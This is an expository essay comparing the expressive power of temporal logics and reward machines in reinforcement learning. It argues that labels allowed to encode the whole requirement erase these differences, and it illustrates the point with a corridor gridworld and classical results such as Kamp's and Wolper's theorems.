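# When labels can encode the whole requirement: what comparisons of specification languages still show

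## Trajectories, labels and what it means for one language to express more

A specification language is a formal notation for stating what a system should do. Engineers use such languages to check circuits and programs. Designers also use them in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, to set the agent's task. Linear temporal logic (LTL), introduced in 1977, expresses requirements with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Reward machines, introduced in 2018, are small automata that give reward as the agent progresses through a task. Both take labels as input. A label is a named fact, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine", that is true or false at each step of a run.

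Theorists compare these languages by expressive power, meaning which requirements one language can state and another cannot. The result depends on which facts can serve as labels. If any fact can be a label, a single label can mean "the requirement is met", and these differences disappear.

### A corridor with a coffee machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains its notation with an office gridworld, in which a robot fetches coffee and mail and must not step on the decorations. A much smaller example, a corridor of four cells, is enough for most purposes. The cells are the states of the environment and are numbered 0 to 3. The coffee machine is in cell 0, the office is in cell 3, and the robot starts in cell 1. The actions, left and right, move the robot by one cell, unless it pushes against an end wall, in which case it stays where it is.

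A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Two trajectories will come up repeatedly:

- the coffee run: 1, left, 0, right, 1, right, 2, right, 3
- the empty run: 1, right, 2, left, 1, right, 2, right, 3

Both reach the office at step 4, but only the coffee run passes the coffee machine on the way.

A labelling is the rule that determines which labels hold at each step. Here "coffee" holds in cell 0 and "office" in cell 3. Applying the labelling to a trajectory produces a trace, the sequence of label sets, which leaves out the geometry. The trace of the coffee run is ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, obtain the same trace on a 12-by-9 grid, from a robot that steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and then moves down twice.

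A labelling can drop information that the task depends on. Without the label "coffee", the coffee run and the empty run have the same trace, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {office}, so no formula or machine can accept one and reject the other, however rich the language. Parac and colleagues therefore require a labelling to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example where a labelling fails to do this. In a ten-state office, a reward machine encodes the coffee task under the true labelling, but no reward machine encodes it under another labelling that is ambiguous about where coffee and office hold. The problem can also arise in tasks that don't involve memory. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a reward machine cannot reward an agent for reaching one particular state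 unless some label marks that state.

### Formulas and machines on the same trace

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, so we assume the robot keeps pushing right once it is in the office. The label "office" then holds at step 4 and every later step. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, likewise extend any run that ends by repeating its last state forever.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the standard meaning of the operators. Here, t(i) is the set of labels at step i of trace t.

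- A label a holds at step i if a is in t(i).
- "Next φ" holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.
- "Eventually φ", or F φ, is short for "true until φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
- "Always φ", or G φ, is short for "not eventually not φ": φ holds now and at every later step.

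"Not", "and" and "implies" have their usual meanings. On the coffee run the operators give these values:

| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next coffee | true | false | false | false | false |
| F office | true | true | true | true | true |
| G office | false | false | false | false | true |
| (not coffee) until office | false | false | true | true | true |

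The last row is false at steps 0 and 1 because the robot reaches the coffee machine before the office. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The requirement "coffee, then office" is F(coffee and next F office), which means that at some step the robot is at the machine and at some strictly later step it is in the office. The similar formula G(coffee implies F office) requires that an office visit follow every coffee visit. The empty run satisfies the second formula because it has no coffee visits, but it fails the first.

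LTLf is LTL interpreted over finite traces. Its syntax is the same, as *NeuroSTAR* (2026) notes, but a formula's meaning can change a good deal. Over infinite traces, G F office means that the robot is in the office infinitely often. Over a finite trace, it means only that the robot is in the office at the end, because "eventually office" must hold even at the last step, which has no later steps. LTLf formulas also compile to ordinary finite automata, while LTL formulas compile to Büchi automata, which accept or reject infinite inputs.

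A reward machine has finitely many internal states. At each step it takes in the current label set, moves to a next state and issues a reward. In what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, the reward is a number that depends on the machine's state and the label set; in their general version the machine issues a whole reward function over transitions. For "coffee, then office" a simple machine with three states is enough. It starts in u0 and waits there for "coffee", which takes it to u1. In u1 it waits for "office", which takes it to the terminal state u2 with a reward of 1. Every other step leaves the state unchanged and pays 0. On the coffee run:

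| Step | Cell | Labels | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ∅ | u0 → u0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | {coffee} | u0 → u1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | ∅ | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | ∅ | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | {office} | u1 → u2 | 1 |

On the empty run, the machine never leaves u0 and gives no reward. Both runs end with the same move, right from cell 2 to cell 3, so the reward for that move depends on history, which makes it non-Markovian. It becomes Markovian again if we count the machine's state as part of the world's state. The robot also needs the machine's state, because it has to leave cell 1 to the left the first time and to the right the second time, and a rule based only on the current cell cannot do that reliably.

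### Requirements on one run and on many

A requirement is whatever the designer wants, before anyone has put it into a specification language. A trace property, such as "coffee, then office", is a requirement that a system meets exactly when each of its traces is acceptable on its own. A hyperproperty, such as "the robot is in the office at the same steps in every run", is a requirement on the system's whole set of traces.

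The second requirement is not a trace property. A robot that always makes the coffee run, and so enters the office at step 4, meets the requirement. So does a robot that always goes straight to the office and arrives at step 2. A robot that sometimes does one and sometimes the other does not meet it, but it would if the requirement were a trace property, because both traces would be acceptable.

A trace property is a set of traces, and Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of such sets, one for each permitted system. LTL describes one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers "for every trace" and "for some trace" so that a formula can compare traces. The office example becomes ∀π ∀π′ G(office in π if and only if office in π′). More recently, *HyPOLE* (2026) uses such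 formulas as reinforcement learning objectives for teams of agents.

A requirement can also be a ranking. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies, partial orderings of policies, or partial orderings of trajectories. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The paper goes beyond a plain goal because "reach the goal" treats all failures alike, and a designer may well prefer a robot that stands still to one that drives into a fire.

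### Two meanings of "more expressive"

Once the labelling is fixed, each formula picks out the set of trajectories whose traces satisfy it. Logicians commonly say that language A is at least as expressive as language B if A can pick out every set that B can. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) states this in terms of formulas, requiring every formula of B to have an equivalent in A. If neither language is at least as expressive as the other, the two are incomparable. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) also makes the comparison relative to a class of models, and requires that for each formula of B, a single formula of A agree with it on every model in the class.

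*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares orderings of policies instead. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies it. A reward machine ranks them by expected discounted reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1. The paper counts language A as at least as expressive as B if, in every environment, A can induce every ordering of policies that B can. This test is less strict in one respect, because A may use a different formula in each environment.

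The two senses lead to different conclusions about the same pair of languages. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) places reward machines below LTL because, it argues, reward machines match regular expressions and cannot specify infinite sequences. That conclusion is about sets, whereas Subramani and colleagues compare orderings and find that each language can express tasks that the other cannot. The corridor is enough to show why, even with policies that depend only on the current cell.

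A reward machine can rank three policies in an order that no LTL formula can induce. In this example, the reward machine has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever "coffee" holds, with γ = 0.9. A robot that always goes left reaches the coffee machine at once, stays there and gets a return of 10. A robot that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 gets about 5.3, and one that always goes right gets 0. An LTL formula can't separate all three policies because each produces a single trajectory, so the probability of satisfying the formula is either 0 or 1 and at least two policies must tie.

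For the converse, take the formula F office and a robot that, in every cell, goes right with probability ε and left otherwise. The robot eventually reaches the office with probability 1 if ε is positive, however small, and never reaches it if ε is zero. The formula therefore ranks all policies with positive ε equally, and strictly above the policy with ε = 0. A reward machine cannot reproduce this ranking. Its rewards are bounded and discounted, so those after some late step N contribute almost nothing, and the expected reward up to step N varies continuously with ε. The total expected reward is therefore also continuous in ε, so if it is the same for all positive ε, it must have the same value at ε = 0.

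### Kinds of labelling, from weakest to strongest

The argument about ε used the corridor's labels, which depend only on the robot's current cell, but labels can depend on much more. The kinds of labels below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each includes the ones before it.

1. Labels of the current state. "Office" is one. Finkbeiner's system models and Krug and Neider's office both use labels of this kind.
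2. Labels of a transition, meaning the previous state, the action and the new state. "The robot has just bumped into the office wall" is one, because cell 3 alone does not reveal whether the robot arrived there or was there already. Toro Icarte and colleagues label transitions. So do Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, who add that a user with no labelling to offer can let the label be the transition itself.
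3. Labels of the past, which may depend on everything up to the present step. "The robot has already been to the coffee machine" is one. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, extend the labelling of a reward machine in this way, from single transitions to the whole experience so far. The history variables in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide to a language for specifying software, are a close relative: they record what a system has done without changing what it does.
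4. Labels of the whole trajectory, future included. "The robot will reach the office" is one, and it can be true at step 0. Verification has a counterpart here too, in prophecy variables. In *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) these are fresh propositions that must be true at exactly those steps where a chosen formula about the trace holds, so that a prophecy of "next a" announces a one step early.
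5. Labels of the whole system, whose value on one and the same trajectory can change with the environment or the policy. Imagine a watcher who sees only the office door, and the label "the watcher knows that the robot has been to the coffee machine". If the robot always makes the coffee run, the label is true at step 4. If the robot tosses a coin between the coffee run and the empty run, the label is false at step 4 of the very same coffee run, because the other run would have looked identical from the door. This is how *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) treats knowledge: an agent knows a fact when it holds on all prefixes of the same length that the agent cannot tell apart.

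An expressiveness result that holds for some of these kinds of label may fail for a more general kind. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who label transitions, give counting how often the robot has reached a state as an example of what no reward machine can do. But if labels can describe the past, "the robot has visited the coffee machine exactly as often as the office" can itself be a label, and a machine with one state can reward it.

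The two separations in the corridor differ in the same way. The one built on ε still holds when labels describe the past, since the first N steps still determine all rewards up to step N. It fails when labels can describe the whole trajectory, because a machine that gives a reward of 1 at the start if "the robot will reach the office" is true, and nothing afterwards, ranks policies exactly as F office does. The separation in the other direction holds for all five kinds of label, because a policy with only one possible trajectory satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1, whatever the labels mean.

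## The argument that unrestricted labels make every language equal

For requirements on single runs, the argument has four premises:

1. A requirement is a set R of trajectories, namely the acceptable ones.
2. A label is any rule that makes a named fact true or false at each step of each trajectory.
3. The designer may choose the labels after deciding on R.
4. The language has a formula that holds on a trace exactly when a given label is true at step 0.

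Premise 2 allows a label p that is true at step 0 of every trajectory in R and false everywhere else. Premise 3 lets the designer use it, and by premise 4 the formula "p" then holds on exactly the trajectories in R. Since R can be any set, the language can express every requirement of this kind. Any two languages that satisfy premise 4 are therefore equally expressive, and one can express more than the other only if the labels are limited.

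In the corridor, let R be "coffee, then office". The coffee run now has the trace {p}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, and the empty run has ∅ at every step. The formula p can replace F(coffee and next F office), and a one-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when p holds can replace the three-state machine. The same formula would also express R if R were "the robot spends a prime number of steps at the coffee machine", which no LTL formula or finite automaton can express with the labels "coffee" and "office". Premise 4 is also a weak condition, since even propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, satisfies it.

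### Requirements on a whole system

The second version of the argument replaces R with a hyperproperty H, which is a set of permitted systems. Let p be true at step 0 of every run of a system in H, and false at step 0 of every run of any other system. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so a system with at least one run satisfies p exactly when it is in H.

One example is the requirement that the robot is in the office at the same steps in every run. Here p is true on the coffee run if the robot always makes that run, but false on the same run if the robot sometimes goes straight to the office instead. So p is a label of the whole system, the most permissive of the five kinds.

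With unrestricted labels, HyperLTL loses its advantage over LTL. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* uses a security requirement, generalised non-interference, as an example of what HyperLTL is for. For any two runs, there must be a third that has the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second, so that someone who sees only the public side learns nothing about the secrets. The HyperLTL formula quantifies over three traces, but the LTL formula can be just p if the label p is defined to mean that the system meets this requirement.

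Rankings of policies need separate treatment because a system cannot meet or fail a ranking. Suppose the designer gives each policy a score between 0 and 1. Any real-valued scores can be mapped into this range without changing the ranking. Let p hold at step t of a policy's runs exactly when digit t + 1 of the score, written in binary, is 1. A one-state reward machine that gives a reward of ½ whenever p holds, with γ = ½, then gives each policy a return equal to its score. Subramani and colleagues include arbitrary functions from policies to real numbers among the 17 formalisms they compare. With unrestricted labels, reward machines can express every policy ranking that these functions can.

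Whatever the labels mean, LTL still cannot strictly rank the corridor's three single-run policies. The argument therefore removes every separation that concerns which runs or systems are acceptable, but not this one, which concerns rankings.

### Labels that are always true

At the opposite extreme, where every label is true at every step, all languages are equal because they are equally weak. All infinite trajectories have the same trace, so any language can express at most two requirements, one that every trajectory meets and one that none does. HyperLTL has the same limit, since every system has the same single trace, and a reward machine gives every policy the same return. Finite runs still differ in length, which an LTLf formula can detect, but no language can distinguish two runs of equal length.

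A claim that one language is more expressive than another is therefore meaningful only if the labels distinguish the relevant trajectories without already encoding whether each one satisfies the requirement.

The number of labels is a poor guide to where a labelling lies on this scale. The label p produces only two kinds of trace, so it discards nearly everything about a trajectory except the answer. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in plain language, requires far fewer label sets than environment states. That condition does not exclude p, which needs only two label sets, but the paper also defines labels as a function of the current state, and this does exclude p. Parac and colleagues require traces to determine the reward and the end of the episode. In any task where the reward varies, their condition rules out the opposite extreme, labels that are always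 true, but it does not rule out p.

### Is p a legitimate label?

In logic, an atomic proposition is one that is not built from smaller propositions with words such as "and" or "not". Despite one complaint that p is not "atomic", it meets this condition because it is a single letter. The condition concerns only notation and does not limit what the letter stands for. PRISM is a program that checks probabilistic models, and its manual page *Identifying A Set Of States* lets any true-or-false expression about the model serve as an atomic proposition. The page's example is "the algorithm has terminated successfully".

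Some authors have a more restrictive idea of a label in mind. *LTL2Action* (2021) compares the labelling function to a collection of "event detectors" that fire when a proposition holds. No detector could fire at step 0 because of an office visit at step 4, so this reading excludes p. It does so by restricting when information becomes available. The word "atomic" does not imply that restriction, so anyone whose comparison relies on it has to state it.

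People do write labels that come close to p, which weakens the objection that nobody would write p itself. In PRISM's example, the algorithm must eventually terminate successfully with probability 1. The label contains the whole meaning of "successfully", and the formula adds only "eventually" and the probability.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues go further and use whole formulas of signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals, as the propositions of a reward machine. In one of their tasks, an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. The machine has three states, but the condition for entering the last one is "eventually has_key, and open_door", which expresses nearly the whole task. In another task, a cart with a pole balanced on it must visit a region on the left and then one on the right. A single proposition is true if the cart stays in the left half for 300 steps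 in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200, and the machine ends the episode when that happens. All ten training runs with this label reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed near 800.

A separation result means that one language cannot express a requirement that another can. This covers every formula in the first language, including formulas that nobody would write, so the reply does not exclude p even if no engineer ever wrote it. Excluding p requires a rule, such as a limit on how much computation a label may take.

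A better criticism, and a correct one, is that p only moves all the difficulty into the labelling, where someone still has to work out which trajectories are in R. This work is easy to overlook because, as *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes, much of the literature assumes that the agent can observe the propositions, either perfectly or with some noise. According to Krug and Neider, the user who supplies the labelling must make it general enough to serve many tasks in an environment and specific enough for each one, and so must either keep extending it or foresee every task at the start.

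The criticism does not refute the argument, but it does explain why the conclusion sounds odd. Expressive power belongs to a language together with a class of labels, so comparing only the formulas leaves out the labels, which are also part of the specification.

### Putting the history in the state

The most technical objection is that the state already limits what a label can encode. If labels describe single transitions, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues, a fact about the whole run cannot be a label.

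However, the designer also decides what counts as a state. Start with any environment in which action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and build a second environment as follows:

- A state is a whole history h = s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₜ of the original environment.
- The actions are the same.
- Action a leads from h to the longer history h, a, s′ with probability P(s′ | sₜ, a).

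Each trajectory of the original environment corresponds to exactly one trajectory of the new one, and the two have the same probability if the agent makes the same choices. The new environment's state at step t contains the whole original trajectory up to step t. Any label whose value at step t depends on that history therefore depends only on the current state in the new environment, which makes it memoryless.

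At step 2 of the corridor, for instance, the coffee run and the empty run are both in cell 1, so no label that depends only on the cell can distinguish them. In the new environment, one is in the state (1, left, 0, right, 1) and the other is in (1, right, 2, left, 1). "The robot has already been to the coffee machine" is true in only one of these states. Requiring labels to depend only on the current state therefore restricts very little until someone has fixed the states.

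The idea is old in planning. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that an ordinary decision process can handle rewards for behaviour over time if its states encode enough history. They added that such states are often difficult to design by hand, and gave an algorithm that constructs them from temporal-logic formulas.

*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) calls the complete history "always sufficient but not very useful" as a state. The resources needed to keep it can grow exponentially with its length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives an upper bound of order (|S| + |A|)^H for histories of length H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Even the corridor, with its four cells and two actions, has 2²⁰ histories after 20 moves, more than a million. Complete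 histories also never repeat, and *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) points out that this defeats any algorithm that learns from how often it has visited a state.

These objections to learning from the complete history do not affect what a language can express. A finite summary of the history is also often enough. For "coffee, then office", adding one bit to record whether the robot has been to the coffee machine turns the four cells into seven reachable states. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) learn such a summary as a small automaton whose state becomes part of the environment's state.

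Some definitions block the construction. Subramani and colleagues allow only finitely many states and only policies that depend on the current state. When runs are infinite, the environment of histories has infinitely many states, and a policy that depends only on the current state of that environment can use the whole past of the original one. Their comparison is therefore restricted by finiteness as well as by the definition of a label.

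The construction also doesn't work for labels about the future. At step 0 the history contains only the starting cell, which is the same for the coffee run and the empty run, but p is true on one and false on the other. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* accordingly treats history variables and prophecy variables as separate devices. The published device most similar to p is the kind of prophecy in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, which is a single bit that indicates whether the future of a run lies in a chosen set. That set must be omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it, whereas R can be any set. In reinforcement learning, adding this bit to the state would also change the problem, because a robot in a state marked "this run will be in R" could no longer take an action that leads out of R.

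Labels don't need to depend on the future if the task ends. Let q be true at a step if the run ends there and the complete run is in R. In the coffee task, q is true at step 4 of the coffee run and never true on the empty run. The formula F q expresses R, and q depends only on the past as long as the past determines when a run ends. Parac and colleagues' termination function has the same form, since it takes the history and returns whether the episode is over and whether the agent has achieved the goal. If the state includes the history, q depends only on the current state, so the argument holds for finite episodes even when labels are restricted in this way. Infinite runs are harder because there may be no step at which the run so far determines whether the whole run is acceptable.

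### Symbolic reward machines that read the whole past

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) comes close to this situation by extending reward machines so that transitions can depend on the entire trajectory so far. Each transition has a guard, a true-or-false function of that trajectory that determines whether the machine takes the transition. The reward is a real-valued function of the same trajectory. Zhou and Li combine the machine with an environment by using states that contain the full history, as in the construction above.

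Zhou and Li's motivating example is a gridworld task in which an agent must find a hidden key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With an ordinary reward machine, which reads only current events and gives constant rewards, agents made no progress in five million steps. Zhou and Li then added terms that count past events, such as how often the agent opened a door before it found the key. With the same reward values, agents trained on the new machine did better.

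Krug and Neider remark that, given suitable reward functions, Zhou and Li do not in theory need the machine. If the machine is deterministic, the trajectory so far, τ, determines its internal state, and therefore its next transition and the reward it gives. Call this reward r*(τ). A machine with one state and one transition, whose guard is always true and whose reward function is r*, gives the same reward as the original at every step, so the original machine's internal states add no expressive power.

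The gridworld experiment compares two sets of labels as much as two kinds of machine, because the symbolic machine had access to counts of past events and the ordinary machine did not. An ordinary reward machine could use the same conditions if its labels could describe the past, an extension that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues made. Zhou and Li's formalism still does not allow the unrestricted labels that the full argument requires, since its guards cannot depend on the future of a run or on the system's other runs.

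The internal states do have a practical use. In Zhou and Li's method, an engineer writes the stages of the task and leaves the reward values blank, and an algorithm fills them in from expert demonstrations. They normally used ten demonstrations, but in two of their three tasks one was enough to train an agent to an average return of at least 0.8. With r* alone, the engineer would have to write the whole reward as one function of the history.

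## Propositions fixed in advance, hidden propositions and propositions chosen for the task

Logicians have been proving since the 1960s what one temporal language can express and another cannot. These theorems are still informative when a label can mean "the requirement is met", because in them a proposition is a letter without a fixed meaning, and a formula has to be right for every meaning the letter could have.

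### Kamp's theorem

In 1968, Kamp proved that a temporal logic with "until" and its past-time counterpart, "since", can express exactly what the first-order logic of order can. In this first-order logic, variables stand for steps, and formulas can state that one step comes before another and that a label holds at a step. For example, "coffee, then office" is ∃x ∃y (x < y and coffee(x) and office(y)). For traces read from step 0, "next" and "until" are enough, so Finkbeiner states Kamp's theorem as an equivalence between LTL and first-order logic.

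The theorem's content depends on the definition of "equivalence" in *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014). A proposition is a symbol, and an interpretation can assign it any set of steps. Two formulas are equivalent if they agree at every step under every interpretation. If the interpretation were fixed, every formula would be either true or false at step 0, so the two constants "true" and "false" would be as expressive as first-order logic there.

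By the logicians' definition, the label p from the corridor is not equivalent to F(coffee and next F office). The two formulas agree as long as p means what the designer intends, but some interpretations make p true at step 0 of a trace without any coffee, and there they disagree.

Kamp called temporal logics of this strength "expressively complete". Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, thought the name a poor choice for computer science, because neither logic can express some simple requirements on programs. One of his examples is the requirement that a program check some condition every n steps.

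### A requirement that LTL cannot express

The simplest case is "a holds at every even step", where a is any label and may or may not hold at odd steps. The formula "a, and G(a implies next not a), and G(not a implies next a)" is too strict because it forces a to alternate, so it rejects the trace on which a always holds.

Wolper proved that every other attempt fails too. Let wᵢ be the trace on which a is true at steps 0 to i − 1, false at step i, and true at every later step. He showed that an LTL formula with n occurrences of "next" has the same truth value on all the traces wᵢ with i > n. For example, "a and next next a", which has two occurrences, is false on w₀, true on w₁, false on w₂, and true on every trace from w₃ onwards.

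The proof is by induction on how the formula is built. Since "until" covers "always" and "eventually", four cases are enough:

- **The label a.** It is true at step 0 of wᵢ whenever i > 0.
- **"Not φ" and "φ and ψ".** If the truth values of φ and ψ no longer change once i > n, neither does the truth value of the compound.
- **"Next φ".** Removing the first step of wᵢ leaves wᵢ₋₁, so "next φ" is true on wᵢ exactly when φ is true on wᵢ₋₁. Since φ has only n − 1 occurrences of "next", and i − 1 > n − 1, the claim for φ gives the claim for "next φ".
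- **"φ until ψ".** This is true on wᵢ if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and "φ until ψ" is true on wᵢ₋₁. For i > n, the truth values of φ and ψ are constant. If ψ is true, the whole formula is true for all these i, and if both are false, it is false for all of them. If only φ is true, the value on wᵢ equals the value on wᵢ₋₁, which equals the value on wᵢ₋₂, and so on down to wₙ. Again all i > n share one value.

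The proposition a holds at every even step of wᵢ exactly when i is odd. A formula with n occurrences of "next" has the same truth value on wₙ₊₁ and wₙ₊₂, but only one of these traces meets the requirement, so no formula can express the requirement, however many times it uses "next". The same argument works for every m-th step, for any m from 2 upwards.

The corridor produces these traces. Let a mean "not at the coffee machine". Then the requirement is "the robot is never at the coffee machine at an even step". The robot can first arrive at step 5 by the route 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, or at step 6 by the route 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, where it bumps into the office wall once. With longer detours it can first arrive at any later step, and then leave for good. So with "coffee" as the only label, LTL cannot express the requirement even for this one robot. A finite automaton can, because it only has to track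 whether the current step is even or odd.

### A hidden proposition that alternates

Wolper also gives a formula that does express the requirement, at the price of a new kind of quantifier:

∃q ( q and G(q implies next not q) and G(not q implies next q) and G(q implies a) )

The letter q is not a label of the trajectory. The formula is true on a trace if there is some way to assign true or false to q at every step that makes the part in brackets true. The first three conditions leave only one way, which is to make q true at even steps and false at odd ones. The last condition then says that a holds whenever q does. On w₃ and w₄ this gives:

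| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| a on w₃ | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| a on w₄ | true | true | true | true | false | true |

The formula holds on w₃ because the label a is missing only where q is false. It fails on w₄ because a is missing at step 4, where q is true.

LTL with quantifiers of this kind is called quantified propositional temporal logic, or QPTL, and dates back to Sistla's work in 1983. *Knowledge Compilation for Quantification in Alternating Automata* (2026) presents its grammar as that of LTL plus "∃p. φ", which holds if some infinite sequence of truth values for p makes φ true. *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) describes this quantification as a way to "color" the trace with extra propositions.

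Hiding a proposition removes its intended meaning, and the rest of the formula has to supply that meaning again. This distinguishes a hidden proposition from a label chosen for the task, though the two look similar. If we hide the corridor label p, the formula becomes ∃p. p, which is true on every trace because we can always choose to make p true. Three short conditions are enough to restore the meaning in Wolper's formula, but no conditions would be enough for "the robot spends a prime number of steps at the coffee machine".

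This is because QPTL can express exactly the omega-regular requirements, the ones a finite automaton can recognise. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* quotes this as a known theorem, and both directions can be explained briefly.

A formula can encode an automaton by using one hidden proposition for each state. The formula requires that exactly one of these propositions is true at each step, that the run starts in an initial state, that each change of state is a transition the automaton allows on the current labels, and that an accepting state occurs infinitely often. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton has an accepting run on it.

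A formula can be turned into an automaton from the inside out. Given an automaton for φ that reads q along with the other labels, we get one for ∃q. φ by removing q from the input and letting the automaton guess at each step whether q is true. This adds no states. Negation may require many more states, but still finitely many. Every formula therefore has an equivalent finite automaton, however many quantifiers it contains, so no formula can express the requirement about prime numbers.

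A hidden proposition amounts to a set of steps. According to *Behavioral QLTL* (2021), LTL has only the power of first-order logic, while the quantified logic has the power of monadic second-order logic, whose variables can stand for sets of steps as well as single steps.

Hidden propositions provide the extra power even when each has exactly one possible value at every step. Hodkinson (1993), in *On Gabbay's temporal fixed point operator*, studies a logic with this restriction. Its operator takes a definition of q in terms of earlier values of q, which determines q step by step. For example, the definition "q holds now if and only if q did not hold at the previous step" makes q true at step 0, which has no previous step, then false, then true again, as in Wolper's formula. Hodkinson proves that this logic also has the full power of monadic second-order logic, and that formulas never need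 more than two of these operators nested inside each other.

LTL can also be extended to express every omega-regular requirement by adding new operators. Wolper preferred temporal operators defined by simple grammars, because deciding whether a QPTL formula can be satisfied takes more time than any fixed tower of exponentials. With his grammar operators, the problem stays in the same complexity class as for LTL. Wolper, Vardi and Sistla (1983), in *Reasoning About Infinite Computation Paths*, then used automata as operators, with three different rules for when an automaton accepts an infinite trace. Two of the rules are weaker than the third for a single automaton, but when formulas can nest automata, all three logics express exactly the omega-regular requirements.

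The omega-regular requirements are a natural stopping point because so many constructions agree on them, but not every requirement is omega-regular. Wolper and colleagues note that propositional logic can specify any set of truth assignments, so it is obvious what a complete language for a single step would be. They argue that no such standard exists in advance for infinite traces. Kamp used first-order logic as the standard for "complete", but nothing about traces requires that choice.

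The gap between LTL and the omega-regular requirements also matters in practice. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* checks requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that ..." by treating them as a game. One player builds the first run step by step, and the other responds with the second run. The second player sometimes needs hints about what the first will do later. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that finitely many omega-regular hints are always enough, but that LTL hints are not always enough. In their counterexample, the second player must announce at the start whether b will hold at some even step of the first run. No LTL formula expresses that hint, because of the same limitation that Wolper found.

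With several runs, the expressiveness of a logic also depends on whether a hidden proposition can take different values for different runs. In the extension of HyperLTL that *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* uses, a hidden proposition's value depends only on the step, so at each step it is the same for every run. According to the paper, letting each run have its own values would make the logic considerably more expressive.

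### When the labels get their meaning

These settings differ in the order in which people make their choices. Here λ denotes a labelling, R a requirement and φ a formula.

| When propositions get their meaning | What "every requirement is expressible" would say | Is it true for infinite runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requirement | There is a λ such that for every R there is a φ that expresses R | No |
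| Inside the formula | The same, but φ may contain hidden propositions | No |
| After the requirement | For every R there are a λ and a φ that express R | Yes, by the label p |

The two negative answers follow from counting. The corridor has as many infinite trajectories as there are real numbers, since each infinite sequence of lefts and rights gives one. A requirement is a set of these trajectories, and there are even more such sets. But LTL and QPTL formulas are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them. Once the labelling is fixed, each formula expresses one requirement, so nearly all requirements have no formula. This argument does not rule out the positive answer, because there are as many labellings to choose from as there are requirements.

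For finite episodes, the same count gives specific numbers. In an environment with ten states, where any state can follow itself or any other, there are 10¹⁰ episodes of length ten. A requirement can be any set of these episodes, so there are 2^(10¹⁰) requirements, a number with about three billion digits.

If three labels are fixed and the designer accepts or rejects episodes with a four-state machine, the number of requirements the designer can express is limited. Three labels give 2³ = 8 possible label sets. The machine needs a next state for each of the 32 pairs of state and label set, so there are 4³² = 2⁶⁴ ways to choose its transitions. Each of the 4 states either accepts or rejects when the episode ends, which multiplies the count by 2⁴. With a fixed starting state, there are at most 2⁶⁸ machines, a 21-digit number, and they express at most that many requirements.

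Part of the shortfall is due to the labels, since 8 label sets cannot tell ten states apart. A fourth label would solve this, because 16 label sets are enough to give every state its own. The rest is due to the size of the machine, since even with four labels there are at most 2¹³² machines with four states. With four labels and enough states, a machine could store the list of acceptable episodes. The impossibility therefore depends on a limit on machine size for finite episodes, but not for infinite runs.

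The designer could also assign the three labels after seeing the requirement, but based only on the current state. Each of the ten states can have any of 8 label sets, so there are 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ labellings, and the bound rises from 2⁶⁸ to 2⁹⁸, still far below 2^(10¹⁰). Choosing the labels after seeing the requirement therefore makes the comparison trivial only if the labels can also depend on enough of the episode.

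### A test for restricted labels

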